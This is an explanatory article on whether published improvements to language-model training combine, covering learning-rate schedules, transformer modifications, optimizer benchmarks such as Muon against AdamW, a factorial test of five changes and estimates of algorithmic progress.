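| B | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| A and B | 3.00 | 2.96 |

At the old rate, the pair is worse than either change alone. At the right rates, the gains add up exactly.

The learning rate schedule, like the learning rate itself, can make a comparison misleading. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares training with and without weight decay. The run with weight decay ended with higher loss when the learning rate fell only during the last tenth of training, but with lower loss when the rate fell over a longer period. Weight decay sped up learning early on but also made the updates noisier, and the noise hid the benefit until the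 learning rate had been low for long enough.

### Sorted data and a falling learning rate

*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a conflict between two changes to language model training. The first sorts the training text so that the best comes last, when the model is less likely to forget it. The second lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the noise in the parameters. Each lowers the validation loss by itself.

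Lowering the learning rate during training conflicts with saving the best text for last, because the learning rate determines how much the model changes in response to each piece of text. Luo and colleagues lowered it from 0.003 to 0.00001. For a gradient of the same size, text seen at the end then moves the parameters 1/300 as far as text seen at the peak rate.

The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. As an alternative to lowering the learning rate, they kept it constant and averaged the parameters from the last six saved copies of the model, which also reduces noise. The scores are averages over eight standard tests.

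| Order of the text | Falling learning rate | Constant rate with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 50.56 | 49.94 |
| Best text last | 50.34 | 50.95 |

Sorting lowered the score by 0.22 points with the falling learning rate and raised it by 1.01 with averaging, an interaction of 1.23 points. The 0.22-point loss could be due to chance, so it is better evidence that sorting stopped helping than that it did harm.

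Luo and colleagues then retuned the final learning rate for each order. Shuffled text did best with a final rate near zero, and sorted text did best at about 0.001, a third of the peak. When each used its best rate, sorted text did better, so this conflict is also only apparent. Earlier researchers had mostly tested sorting with schedules that suited shuffled text, which may be why they found so little benefit. The combination of sorting, a moderate decay and averaging scored 1.64 points higher than shuffled text with the usual decay.

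Averaging could replace a falling learning rate because the two do much the same job. *WSM* (2025) reports trying both together, in either order, on shuffled and otherwise ordinary training runs, and neither order improved on using one alone. This complete overlap is useful here because when two methods conflict, a builder can replace one with a substitute that lacks its side effect.

Developers face a similar choice when they add specialized text late in training. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) covers more than 250 runs, mostly with a fixed amount of mathematical text. Changing only the learning-rate schedule reversed the ranking of the data schedules. If the learning rate fell throughout the last phase of training, it was better to introduce the mathematics early in that phase and mix it with ordinary web text, but if the rate stayed constant,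 it was better to save all the mathematics for the end.

Tuning the data schedule alone wasn't enough to find the best combination of data and learning-rate schedules. The best mixture under the steadily falling rate had a higher loss on mathematical text than the same mixture when the rate began to fall only as the mathematical text arrived. Starting the decay later still lowered the loss further, and in all 19 sweeps the best decay took up only the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period with mathematical text. Some developers start the decay and the change in data together. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose developers lowered the learning rate and raised the share of curated text in the same final phase of 400 billion tokens.

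### How to tell the two kinds apart

To tell whether two improvements conflict or only need retuning, an experimenter can train the baseline, each improvement alone, and both together, tuning each of the four recipes separately. Retuning only the combination would favour it, because some of its gain could come from better settings that would also have helped the baseline. All four recipes should get the same number of tuning trials, and if one does best at the edge of the range of settings tried, the experimenter should extend that range. The best result of many trials is partly due to luck, so the experimenter should rerun each recipe's best settings with new random seeds before comparing them.

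A search that tunes A and B together needs a lower limit on the strength of each. If it can set the dropout rate to zero, for example, the joint recipe can always match the recipe without dropout, and no conflict will ever appear.

Tuning each recipe separately takes many runs. Trying eight learning rates and three strengths of weight decay on four recipes takes 96, and repeating the best setting for each recipe with five fresh seeds adds another 20. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, separately for every architecture, using only 5 per cent of the normal amount of text. They then fitted a curve to predict the best rate for larger models. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes short runs at four constant learning rates for each variant of a model.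 The best rate for a variant was the highest one that didn't make its loss jump suddenly. Short runs are less reliable for changes such as stochastic depth, which hurt ResNet-50 in 100-epoch runs but helped it in 600-epoch runs.

The best learning rate for later training can also depend on the optimizer used in the first stage, as well as the current one. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found this, so it tuned every pairing of optimizers separately.

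Partial tuning can still be informative if it puts the new method at a disadvantage. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tuned the learning rate only for models without its method, then reused that rate for models with it. A gain under these conditions is credible, but a loss would have been ambiguous because the method might only have needed a different rate.

The experimenter also has to decide which result to tune for. A falling learning rate lowers the loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after further training on example answers if the learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining. Anyone who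 planned to do this further training but compared the schedules only at the end of pretraining would have chosen the wrong one.

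## Published gains that shrink or vanish in a common test

Several published improvements can gain little together because they overlap, because they conflict, or because some of the reported gains never existed. If a paper reports a gain of 0.4 points for a change whose true effect is zero, the change will add nothing to any training recipe. To someone who trusts the published figure, the change will seem to overlap completely with the others.

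A published gain can be false because the baseline had poor settings, because the change works only in the codebase where its inventors tested it, or because researchers tried many changes and reported the luckiest run. Other researchers check which gains are real by running many published changes in a common test, with the same code, data and budget.

### Reporting the luckiest run

Suppose a group tries 20 changes to an image classifier, none of which has any effect. The baseline's accuracy averages 76 per cent over many seeds, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the group trains the classifier once with each change, the best of the 20 runs will, on average, score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, an apparent gain of 0.37 points. The chance that at least one change appears to gain 0.3 points or more is about 75 per cent.

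Suppose five groups do this and each publishes its best change. Someone who combines the five changes expects a gain of about 1.9 points but gets none. The same thing happens if 20 groups each test one change and only the group with the best result publishes.

If the first group retrains its winning change with five new seeds and averages only those runs, the expected gain is zero. Including the original run would leave a sixth of the false gain in the average.

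### A baseline stopped halfway

Even a well-tuned baseline can look slow if it is compared with a new method before its learning rate schedule ends. Suppose the two reach the same loss after 100,000 steps, but the new method's steps are faster, so it finishes in 70 hours instead of 100. At 70 hours, the new method looks much better because the baseline's learning rate is still high and its loss hasn't yet made its final drop. A baseline with a schedule planned for 70 hours might have done just as well.

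In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found this flaw in several papers on faster training. They retested six methods on two small language models, BERT and T5. Each run had a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a reference machine, and the learning rate fell to its final value within that budget. Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and copies its layers to build a deeper one, while layer dropping skips random layers. Two other methods pick the most useful examples for each batch. The last two, Lion and Sophia, are optimizers that their inventors had reported to train faster than AdamW.

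After 24 hours of training, none of the six methods clearly improved results on downstream tasks. Layer stacking helped in short runs. On a test of following instructions, T5 scored 38.9 with layer stacking and 34.2 without it after 6 hours, but after 24 hours it scored 38.9 with stacking and 39.5 without. On a set of language-understanding tasks, BERT scored 72.3 with Sophia and 77.9 with AdamW.

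The extra computation needed to choose examples doesn't explain why those two methods failed. When Kaddour and colleagues repeated the test without counting that computation, the methods scored 77.9 and 77.2 on language understanding, compared with 77.8 for the baseline. All of these runs used a single GPU and lasted at most a day, so the results may not hold for larger models.

### Transformer changes in one codebase

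By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models still stayed close to the original 2017 design. To explain why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, built more than 40 variants in one codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million parameters.

Most variants roughly matched the baseline's parameter count or amount of computation, and nearly all used its hyperparameters. Each model first trained on 34 billion tokens of web text by filling in missing passages, then trained further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. A second copy of each variant trained from scratch to translate English into German. The team also ran each variant five times, each for an eighth of the full length, to see how much results varied by chance.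 The baseline's loss in these short runs had a standard deviation of 0.005 nats.

| Variant | Final loss (nats) | Language understanding | Translation | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 | 3.53 |
| GeGLU | 1.792 | 75.96 | 26.87 | 3.55 |
| RMS normalization | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 76.77 | 26.82 | 2.24 |
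| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.38 | 26.81 | 3.18 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.67 | 26.58 | 3.09 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.31 | 26.80 | 3.33 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.13 | 23.91 | 0.88 |

Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, and many made results worse. The ones that helped with little or no extra computation were small. They included SwiGLU and GeGLU, two gated feed-forward layers in which some signals control others. Another was RMS normalization, a simpler way to keep signals at a steady size, which also sped up training.

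Other successful changes used more resources. The mixture of softmaxes, a more flexible way of producing the output probabilities, ran 36 per cent slower than the baseline. The Switch Transformer has 1.1 billion parameters, but it uses only some of them for each token, so it does little more arithmetic than the baseline.

Several of the techniques that did well in the test, including the Switch Transformer, came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used to run it. They doubted that the codebase was unusual, since one of the transformer's inventors had helped to write it and it had produced leading models. They also found no signs of errors in their reimplementations. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. They conjecture that the benefit of a change often depends on details of the implementation, so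 it doesn't carry over to other code or other tasks.

The study doesn't test that conjecture directly, because no change ran in two codebases. A method's advantage in its original codebase could also come from hyperparameters, if the settings there suit the methods developed in it. The team argued that a truly useful change should work without retuning, but did try retuning one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Two of the 25 configurations beat the first attempt. The best lowered the loss in short runs from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the Universal Transformer's result, but the retuning provides little evidence about the other variants.

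Sophia is a clearer case of a gain that depended on the code. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that Sophia's inventors tuned the learning rate of their AdamW baseline, but that their code didn't fully shuffle the training text. AdamW's best learning rate was much lower with that text than with properly shuffled text. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the text, Sophia didn't train models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters significantly faster than AdamW did.

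### Newer changes and larger models

SwiGLU and RMS normalization have since become standard in language models, including the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore included both in its baseline when it repeated the experiment with 19 newer changes and small combinations. It trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and compared their average scores on 12 tests.

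If all 19 changes had no effect, testing each at the usual 5 per cent error rate would give a 62 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) that at least one passed. Zhao, Lu and colleagues therefore divided the permitted error rate by 19. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. Only two of the six improvements passed the stricter test. The threshold is rough because the standard deviation comes from three baseline runs.

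One of the two, Softpick, sets a transformer's small attention weights to exactly zero. These weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Softpick scored 49.22 per cent, compared with 48.29 for the baseline. Two runs with other seeds scored 49.05 and 49.31, almost the same on average, so a lucky seed explains very little of the gain. The other, HybridNorm, moves some of the normalization layers. In a model of 3 billion parameters, its training broke down with all three seeds, although a different learning rate might have prevented this.

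A real gain can also fail to add to the gains from other changes. QK-Norm rescales some of the signals the network uses to calculate attention weights, and selective attention gives less weight to distracting tokens.

| Model size | QK-Norm alone (points) | Selective attention alone (points) | Both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 3 billion parameters | 1.39 | 1.07 | 1.18 |

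At both sizes, QK-Norm and selective attention together gained less than QK-Norm alone. The figures come from single runs, so the small loss from adding selective attention could be chance, but it appeared at both sizes, which suggests that the benefits of the two changes overlap.

A common test can also make useful changes look ineffective, because it uses only one baseline. GeGLU was among the winners in 2021 but gained only 0.05 points here, where it replaced its close relative SwiGLU. LayerScale lowered the score by 0.9 points, perhaps because this baseline contained SwiGLU, and the two had conflicted in the image network ViT-5. Hyper-connections, a way of linking layers through several channels, also did badly, but the shared code allowed only a reduced version of the method. A poor result can therefore mean that the original gain was false, that the baseline already includes the benefit,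 or that the baseline conflicts with the change.

Some of the failures would not have shown up in training loss alone. Sigmoid attention, which replaces the usual calculation of attention weights, ended with a validation loss only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, but its test score was 16 points lower.

### Optimizers against a tuned AdamW

Papers on new optimizers commonly claim speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Many use an AdamW baseline copied from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, including its peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that raising only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer with a claimed speedup of 2 might therefore be no faster than AdamW with a suitable learning rate.

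They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which is a common estimate of the best use of a fixed compute budget. Tuning went through three phases:

- For the smaller models, they tried a full range of values for one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. They went through all the hyperparameters repeatedly until nothing improved.
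- With more text and models of up to 0.5 billion parameters, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with model size or the amount of text.
- For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values from curves fitted to the earlier results. A full search for AdamW at this size improved on the prediction by no more than 0.003 nats.

This greedy search can miss good pairs of settings, but it gave every optimizer a far more equal chance than the original papers did.

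To measure speedup, they estimated how much text AdamW would need to reach each other optimizer's final loss. This gives a compute-equivalent gain if we ignore the optimizer's own arithmetic, which they put at under 10 per cent with good code. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best, Muon, SOAP and Kron, all work with whole weight matrices and were about 1.3 times as fast in models of up to 0.5 billion parameters. SOAP's inventors, who had tuned their baseline separately, had claimed a speedup of 1.4, one of the claims closest to the measured result.

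The advantage of Muon and SOAP over AdamW shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and no faster than NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW. With eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98 per cent on ten tests and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 per cent. A curve fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

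Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed this trend. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters and used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, an older optimizer of the same kind, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup quickly disappeared when the team kept the small model's settings for the larger models. Dividing both settings by the width of the network, a rule that works well for AdamW, left Muon less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

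Small errors in the loss could account for such different estimates. If the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, an exponent at the low end of published estimates, a 2 per cent error in the loss changes the estimated compute by about 40 per cent. Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving their settings for the larger models, and neither ever gave a better result. Their study is therefore good evidence that imperfect settings can produce a shrinking gain, but it doesn't prove that this happened in the earlier study, where the settings came from a different but also careful search.

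*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a sequel to the earlier study, reports a way to keep more of the gain in the same test. Ordinary Muon again saved only about 10 per cent at 1.2 billion parameters. A version that fixes the size of the weight matrices instead of using weight decay was 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters its final loss was 0.04 nats below AdamW's, though the experimenters chose the hyperparameters for both by hand.

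### Muon in large models

Muon began in a contest for fast training and has now also been tested at close to industrial scale. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained at the chip maker NVIDIA, with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token. In a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens of training text, Muon and AdamW used the same batch size of 25 million tokens. Muon scored 82.5 on mathematics to AdamW's 79.7, and 58.2 to 54.5 on a hard test of general knowledge. Both scored 62.2 on programming.

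At 72 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon scored higher than the one trained with AdamW on programming (63.5 to 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 to 84.0). Muon's batches were also twice as large as AdamW's and grew gradually at the start of training, so the optimizer wasn't the only difference. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of AdamW's updates instead of searching for the best value, so the tuning is unlikely to have favoured Muon.

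Batch size may help explain why Muon succeeded in the NVIDIA experiments after looking weak at 1.2 billion parameters. Developers of large models want big batches because these let them spread the work over more chips. In the NVIDIA experiments, AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens. The earlier studies used much smaller batches. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only 0.12 million tokens, so they expected their 1.4x speedup to be a lower limit. Wen and colleagues also suspect that small batches explain why a parallel benchmark ranked Muon below two other optimizers.

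Two other studies tested Muon on smaller models. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* reports on models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. After both were trained further with AdamW, the model that started with Muon solved 33.3 per cent of a set of programming problems, and the one that started with AdamW solved 27.0 per cent. On school mathematics, they scored 30.8 and 27.8. Only the further training was repeated with new seeds, so chance differences between the original runs could explain part of Muon's lead.

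*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the optimizers from identical starting parameters on two small language models and two image transformers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs with equal data. With equal training time, it still did better on images but did worse than AdamW on language, because the calculations in a standard version of Muon took up more than half the training time. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. With one randomly chosen configuration, its expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7 per cent, compared with 7.5 for AdamW. Faster code can remove much of the time penalty, but a laboratory that adopts Muon without that code or a budget for tuning could end up worse off.

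Several developers of large models have switched to Muon or a variant of it. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2, which uses a variant, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Their choice is good evidence that Muon works at that scale, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves, or how much of that saving remains when the training recipe already includes other improvements.

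## Five language-model changes tested in combination

Measuring how much of Muon's benefit remains in a recipe that already contains other improvements requires training models with many different combinations. Sengupta did this for Muon and four other published changes, using the same code, data and training budget throughout. The baseline is a transformer with eight layers and about 51.5 million parameters, and each run used 300 million tokens of web text.

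### The five changes

A transformer layer consists of attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. The mixture-of-experts change replaces the feed-forward network in each of seven layers with 33 smaller networks, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks three of the other 32 for each token. Each token still uses about the same number of parameters, but the total triples to 161 million.

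The hybrid replaces attention in six layers with Gated DeltaNet. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, while Gated DeltaNet updates a fixed-size memory after each token. Extra normalization rescales the output of each part of a layer as well as its input. The attention gate multiplies attention's output by learned factors between 0 and 1. The gate adds parameters, so Sengupta narrowed the feed-forward networks to compensate. The experiment therefore tests whether a gate is a better use of those parameters than wider feed-forward networks, not whether adding a gate without narrowing them would help.

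The last change trains the main weight matrices with Muon instead of AdamW, at a learning rate chosen for Muon.

### Average effects

Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations: the five with one change, the ten with three, and the one with all five. He or she ran each combination with two seeds. On average, experts lowered the loss by 0.098 nats, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and extra normalization by 0.019. The gate raised it by 0.002. With both seeds, the combination with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16.

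Repeated runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, so of the five average effects, only the gate's could easily be due to chance. With a single seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, using a method that assumes most effects are zero. That estimate was 0.020 nats, nearly six times too high, and it made the benefit of extra normalization look like noise.

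### Do the gains add up?

Sengupta concludes that the gains "mostly combine". For each pair of changes, the study compares the runs that contain both or neither with the runs that contain exactly one. The largest contrast was 0.012 nats, which is below Sengupta's threshold of 0.02 for practical importance even with its margin of error.

However, such a contrast is only half the amount by which one change alters the other's benefit. A contrast of 0.012 nats therefore means a difference of 0.024 nats, which is large for changes that gain 0.04 or 0.05 on average. The table gives the benefits implied by the larger contrasts, assuming that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

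| Change | Other change | Gain without the other (nats) | Gain with the other (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Hybrid | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Hybrid | Muon | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Gate | Muon | 0.010 | −0.013 |
| Muon | Experts | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| Extra normalization | Experts | 0.008 | 0.031 |

Adding the hybrid reduces Muon's benefit by about 40 per cent, and adding Muon halves the hybrid's benefit. Adding experts increases the benefit of both Muon and extra normalization. These reductions and increases partly cancel in the full recipe.

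A more direct test compares the joint gain with the sum of the standalone gains. Sengupta reports only one standalone gain, 0.019 nats for the gate with the first seed. The other four can be calculated from the published figures without any assumption about interactions, because the 15 contrasts and the loss of the five-change recipe together determine the loss of every recipe in the selection.

| Change | Standalone gain, first seed (nats) | Average gain, first seed (nats) |
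|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| Muon | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Hybrid | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| Extra normalization | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Gate | 0.019 | −0.002 |

Together, the five changes lowered the loss by 0.22 nats, about three-quarters of the 0.29 nats that their standalone gains add up to. "Mostly combine" is a fair description, but the overlap is substantial. Little of the shortfall comes from adding the gains in nats instead of compounding them as percentages. If 1.9 nats of the loss are unpredictable, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for another small transformer, and each change removed the same fraction of the rest whether used alone or with the others, the joint gain would have been 0.27 nats. The five changes together still beat the best single change, experts, by 0.13 nats.

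These standalone gains were all measured against a single baseline run. Chance variation in that run could explain the overlap only if its loss were about 0.017 nats too high, which is nearly five times the standard deviation between runs.

The baseline run also tests the assumption behind the table of pairs, that only pairs of changes interact. If that were true, the joint gain would equal the sum of the five average gains, which is 0.199 nats for this seed. The actual gain is about 0.02 nats higher, roughly four times what chance would typically produce, so some interactions among three or more changes must exist. If the difference were spread evenly over the 16 possible interactions of this kind, each would be about 0.001 nats and would barely affect the table. If a few of them account for most of the difference, some of the apparent pair interactions could be wrong.

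### Limits of the design

The experiment cannot settle this because of aliasing: in the half of the combinations that was run, the contrast for the interaction between Muon and the hybrid is identical to the one for the three-way interaction among the gate, extra normalization and experts. Running some of the other 16 combinations would separate the two. Those 16 also include every recipe with four changes, so the experiment has no leave-one-out ablations. The gate's average effect is near zero, but it is not known whether removing it from the full recipe would help.

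Part of the gain from experts comes from size, since those models have three times as many total parameters. Sengupta also didn't match training time, so the results don't show which recipe is best for a given number of hours.

Tuning is a more serious problem for the interactions. Sengupta chose one peak learning rate for AdamW and one for Muon, and used them for every architecture. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers trained a standard transformer and one without feed-forward networks, each with 24 million parameters, on 5 billion tokens. When each optimizer used the same learning rate on both networks, Muon beat AdamW by 0.030 nats on the standard network and by 0.048 on the other. When each combination had its own best rate, Muon lost by 0.017 nats on the standard network and won by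 0.022 on the other. After 30 billion tokens, the two optimizers were within about 0.002 nats on both networks. An interaction measured at 300 million tokens may therefore be a poor guide to longer training.

Other experiments support some of the interactions with Muon. *OmniOpt* (2026) tests two refinements of Muon. Their gains partly add up on standard transformers, but on a Gated DeltaNet model, using both did no better than using the more effective one alone. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that Muon improved every design tested at 350 million parameters, but by different amounts for ordinary attention and Gated DeltaNet.

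The evidence is mixed on whether experts help more with Muon than with AdamW. In *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026), experts improved a measure of image quality by 12 to 20 per cent with AdamW and by 24 to 40 per cent with Muon and a variant of it. In *Muon*, Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) found no such boost in small language models, where experts combined with a compressed form of attention cut the compute needed to reach a target by 10 per cent with AdamW and 8 per cent with Muon.

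Combining Muon with mixture-of-experts layers can also make the experts' workloads uneven. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained models with 55 million active parameters, close to the size of Sengupta's. Muon lowered the loss, but early in training the busiest expert in the first expert layer received four to seven times an equal share of tokens. Halving Muon's learning rate made that layer much easier to balance and slightly lowered the loss, even though Hernanz had already tuned the rate on shorter runs. Sengupta's recipe with Muon and experts might also have done better with its own learning rate.

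### Changes that need each other

An older study found much stronger dependence. In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) tried to train the best BERT-like language model they could on a single GPU in one day. They tested many published changes, most of which did not help. Transformer designs of the same size learned about equally fast per token, so the architecture changes that helped were mostly those that made each training step faster, such as removing the constants that layers add to their outputs.

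Geiping and Goldstein then reverted one group of changes at a time to BERT's original choices. The scores are averages over a set of language-understanding tests.

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Full new recipe | 78.6 |
| With the original data | 77.3 |
| With the original training settings | 50.2 |
| With the original architecture | 27.7 |
| Original BERT recipe, stopped after one day | 52.2 |

The three losses sum to 80.6 points, three times the joint gain of 26.4, which indicates that the changes depend on one another. Restoring only the old architecture was worse than restoring everything. The new recipe's high learning rate works only if the network normalizes signals before each part of a layer, which the original BERT doesn't do. When Geiping and Goldstein kept the few changes that stable training required, the loss from restoring the rest of the architecture fell to 1.9 points, and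 the loss from the rest of the training settings fell to 0.5.

In *ATMA*, Akbar (2026) found a similar dependence by testing every combination of three kinds of attention, five kinds of regularization and three on/off choices. One of the on/off choices was whether to include a memory similar to Gated DeltaNet's. Akbar trained each of the 120 models on about a billion tokens, in passages of about 2,000 tokens, then tested whether it could retrieve a five-token target from a text of about 64,000 tokens.

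The memory raised accuracy by 47.8 points on average with Polar attention, Akbar's own design, and helped in all 20 matched pairs. With attention that has no information about word order, it added 4.6 points and helped in only 11 pairs. It added nothing with RoPE, the usual way to encode word order, so a researcher who tested it only on a standard RoPE model would have rejected it.

The models with RoPE scored zero with or without the memory, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a benefit. Akbar also ran each combination only once, and results on long texts can vary widely between runs. Three models without information about word order had almost the same loss on short passages (2.81 to 2.82 nats), but their losses ranged from 4.07 to 10.77 nats on texts of 256,000 tokens. The result for Polar attention is more reliable because it was consistent across 20 pairs.

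### Refinements stacked in sequence

*Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) describes a network that divides each token's internal vector into three equal parts and rotates them by angles 120 degrees apart. In a model with 5.5 million parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, where lower is better) was 53.85 with RoPE alone, 62.29 with this design in place of RoPE, and 46.20 with both.

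Abu Ayyash then added six refinements, one after another, to the best version. Because the early failures might have distorted the later tests, Abu Ayyash also trained all 64 combinations of the six. The last column gives each refinement's average effect over those 64 runs.

| Refinement, in the order added | Perplexity | Change from previous step | Average effect in all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
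| Starting model | 45.48 | | |
| Attention heads aligned with the three parts | 45.39 | −0.09 | −0.74 |
| Separate normalization for each part | 45.22 | −0.17 | +1.91 |
| Parts forced to sum to zero | 46.58 | +1.36 | +1.22 |
| Dropout of a whole part | 52.44 | +5.86 | +4.12 |
| Narrower network | 62.21 | +9.77 | +9.06 |
| Learned rotation offsets | 59.68 | −2.53 | −0.005 |

Only the first two changes improved on the starting model. The learned offsets seemed to help when added last, but they only recovered part of the damage from earlier steps and had no effect on average. Separate normalization helped slightly when added in sequence but hurt on average. In runs ten times as long, it lowered perplexity by about 0.02, which is less than the variation of about 0.05 between seeds. Longer training therefore removed the harm but didn't show a clear benefit.

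This is a small, weak counterexample to the idea that improvements add up. All six refinements were one author's ideas for one design, and no earlier experiment had shown that any of them worked. Their failure shows that plausible ideas often don't help, but not that proven improvements lose their value when combined.

Developers of larger models usually can't afford a factorial experiment. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss language model, tested changes one at a time on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A new activation function, which determines how units respond to their inputs, lowered the loss by 0.040 nats, the optimizer AdEMAMix by 0.035, and a new learning-rate schedule by 0.004. These gains sum to 0.079, but the three changes and several smaller ones together lowered the loss of a 3-billion-parameter model by 0.063, about 80 per cent of the sum. The share was similar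 in Sengupta's experiment, but here the shortfall could be due either to overlap between the changes or to the difference in model size.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test in which the Russian company Yandex added changes in steps, using 2 trillion tokens for each run, nearly 7,000 times as many as Sengupta. The average test score rose from 63.03 to 66.95 with new training data, to 68.61 with a new architecture and to 69.12 with new hyperparameters. The new architecture lowered the mathematics score by 0.7 points, and the new hyperparameters then raised it by 3.3. Yandex didn't try the new hyperparameters with the old architecture, so it's unclear whether they helped because they suit the new architecture or would have helped with either one.

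## Compute savings multiplied on paper and measured together

Estimates of how fast AI training has improved usually assume that compute-equivalent gains multiply, so that gains of 2 and 3 combine into a gain of 6. That holds only if each change saves the same fraction of compute whether or not the others are present. When people apply a saving measured in small training runs to large ones, they also assume that the saving doesn't vary with the amount of compute.

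### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of this kind. They collected the size, amount of training text and loss of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They then fitted a formula in which the loss depends on the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, and in which better methods act as if they enlarged both:

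$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

*Y* is the year of publication and *Y*₀ a reference year. The constants α′ and β′ set the pace of progress, so a model from a later year behaves like a larger one trained on more text. In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, or a little over 14 halvings. Later papers often apply the figure to 2012 to 2023, the period the data cover.

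The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation that nobody has measured. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they found no saving of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They also multiplied the figure by a million-fold growth in physical compute to get a 22-billion-fold growth in "effective compute". This assumes that the methods of 2023 are equally useful at every scale, which they warn is doubtful.

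Ho and colleagues estimated the savings from only a few individual changes. They calculated from published scaling laws that a newer rule for dividing compute between parameters and text cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time. For the transformer, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They divided the logarithm of 7 by the logarithm of 20,000 and concluded that the transformer accounts for about a fifth of all progress in the period, a share that makes sense only if savings multiply.

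### Three changes added to a small model

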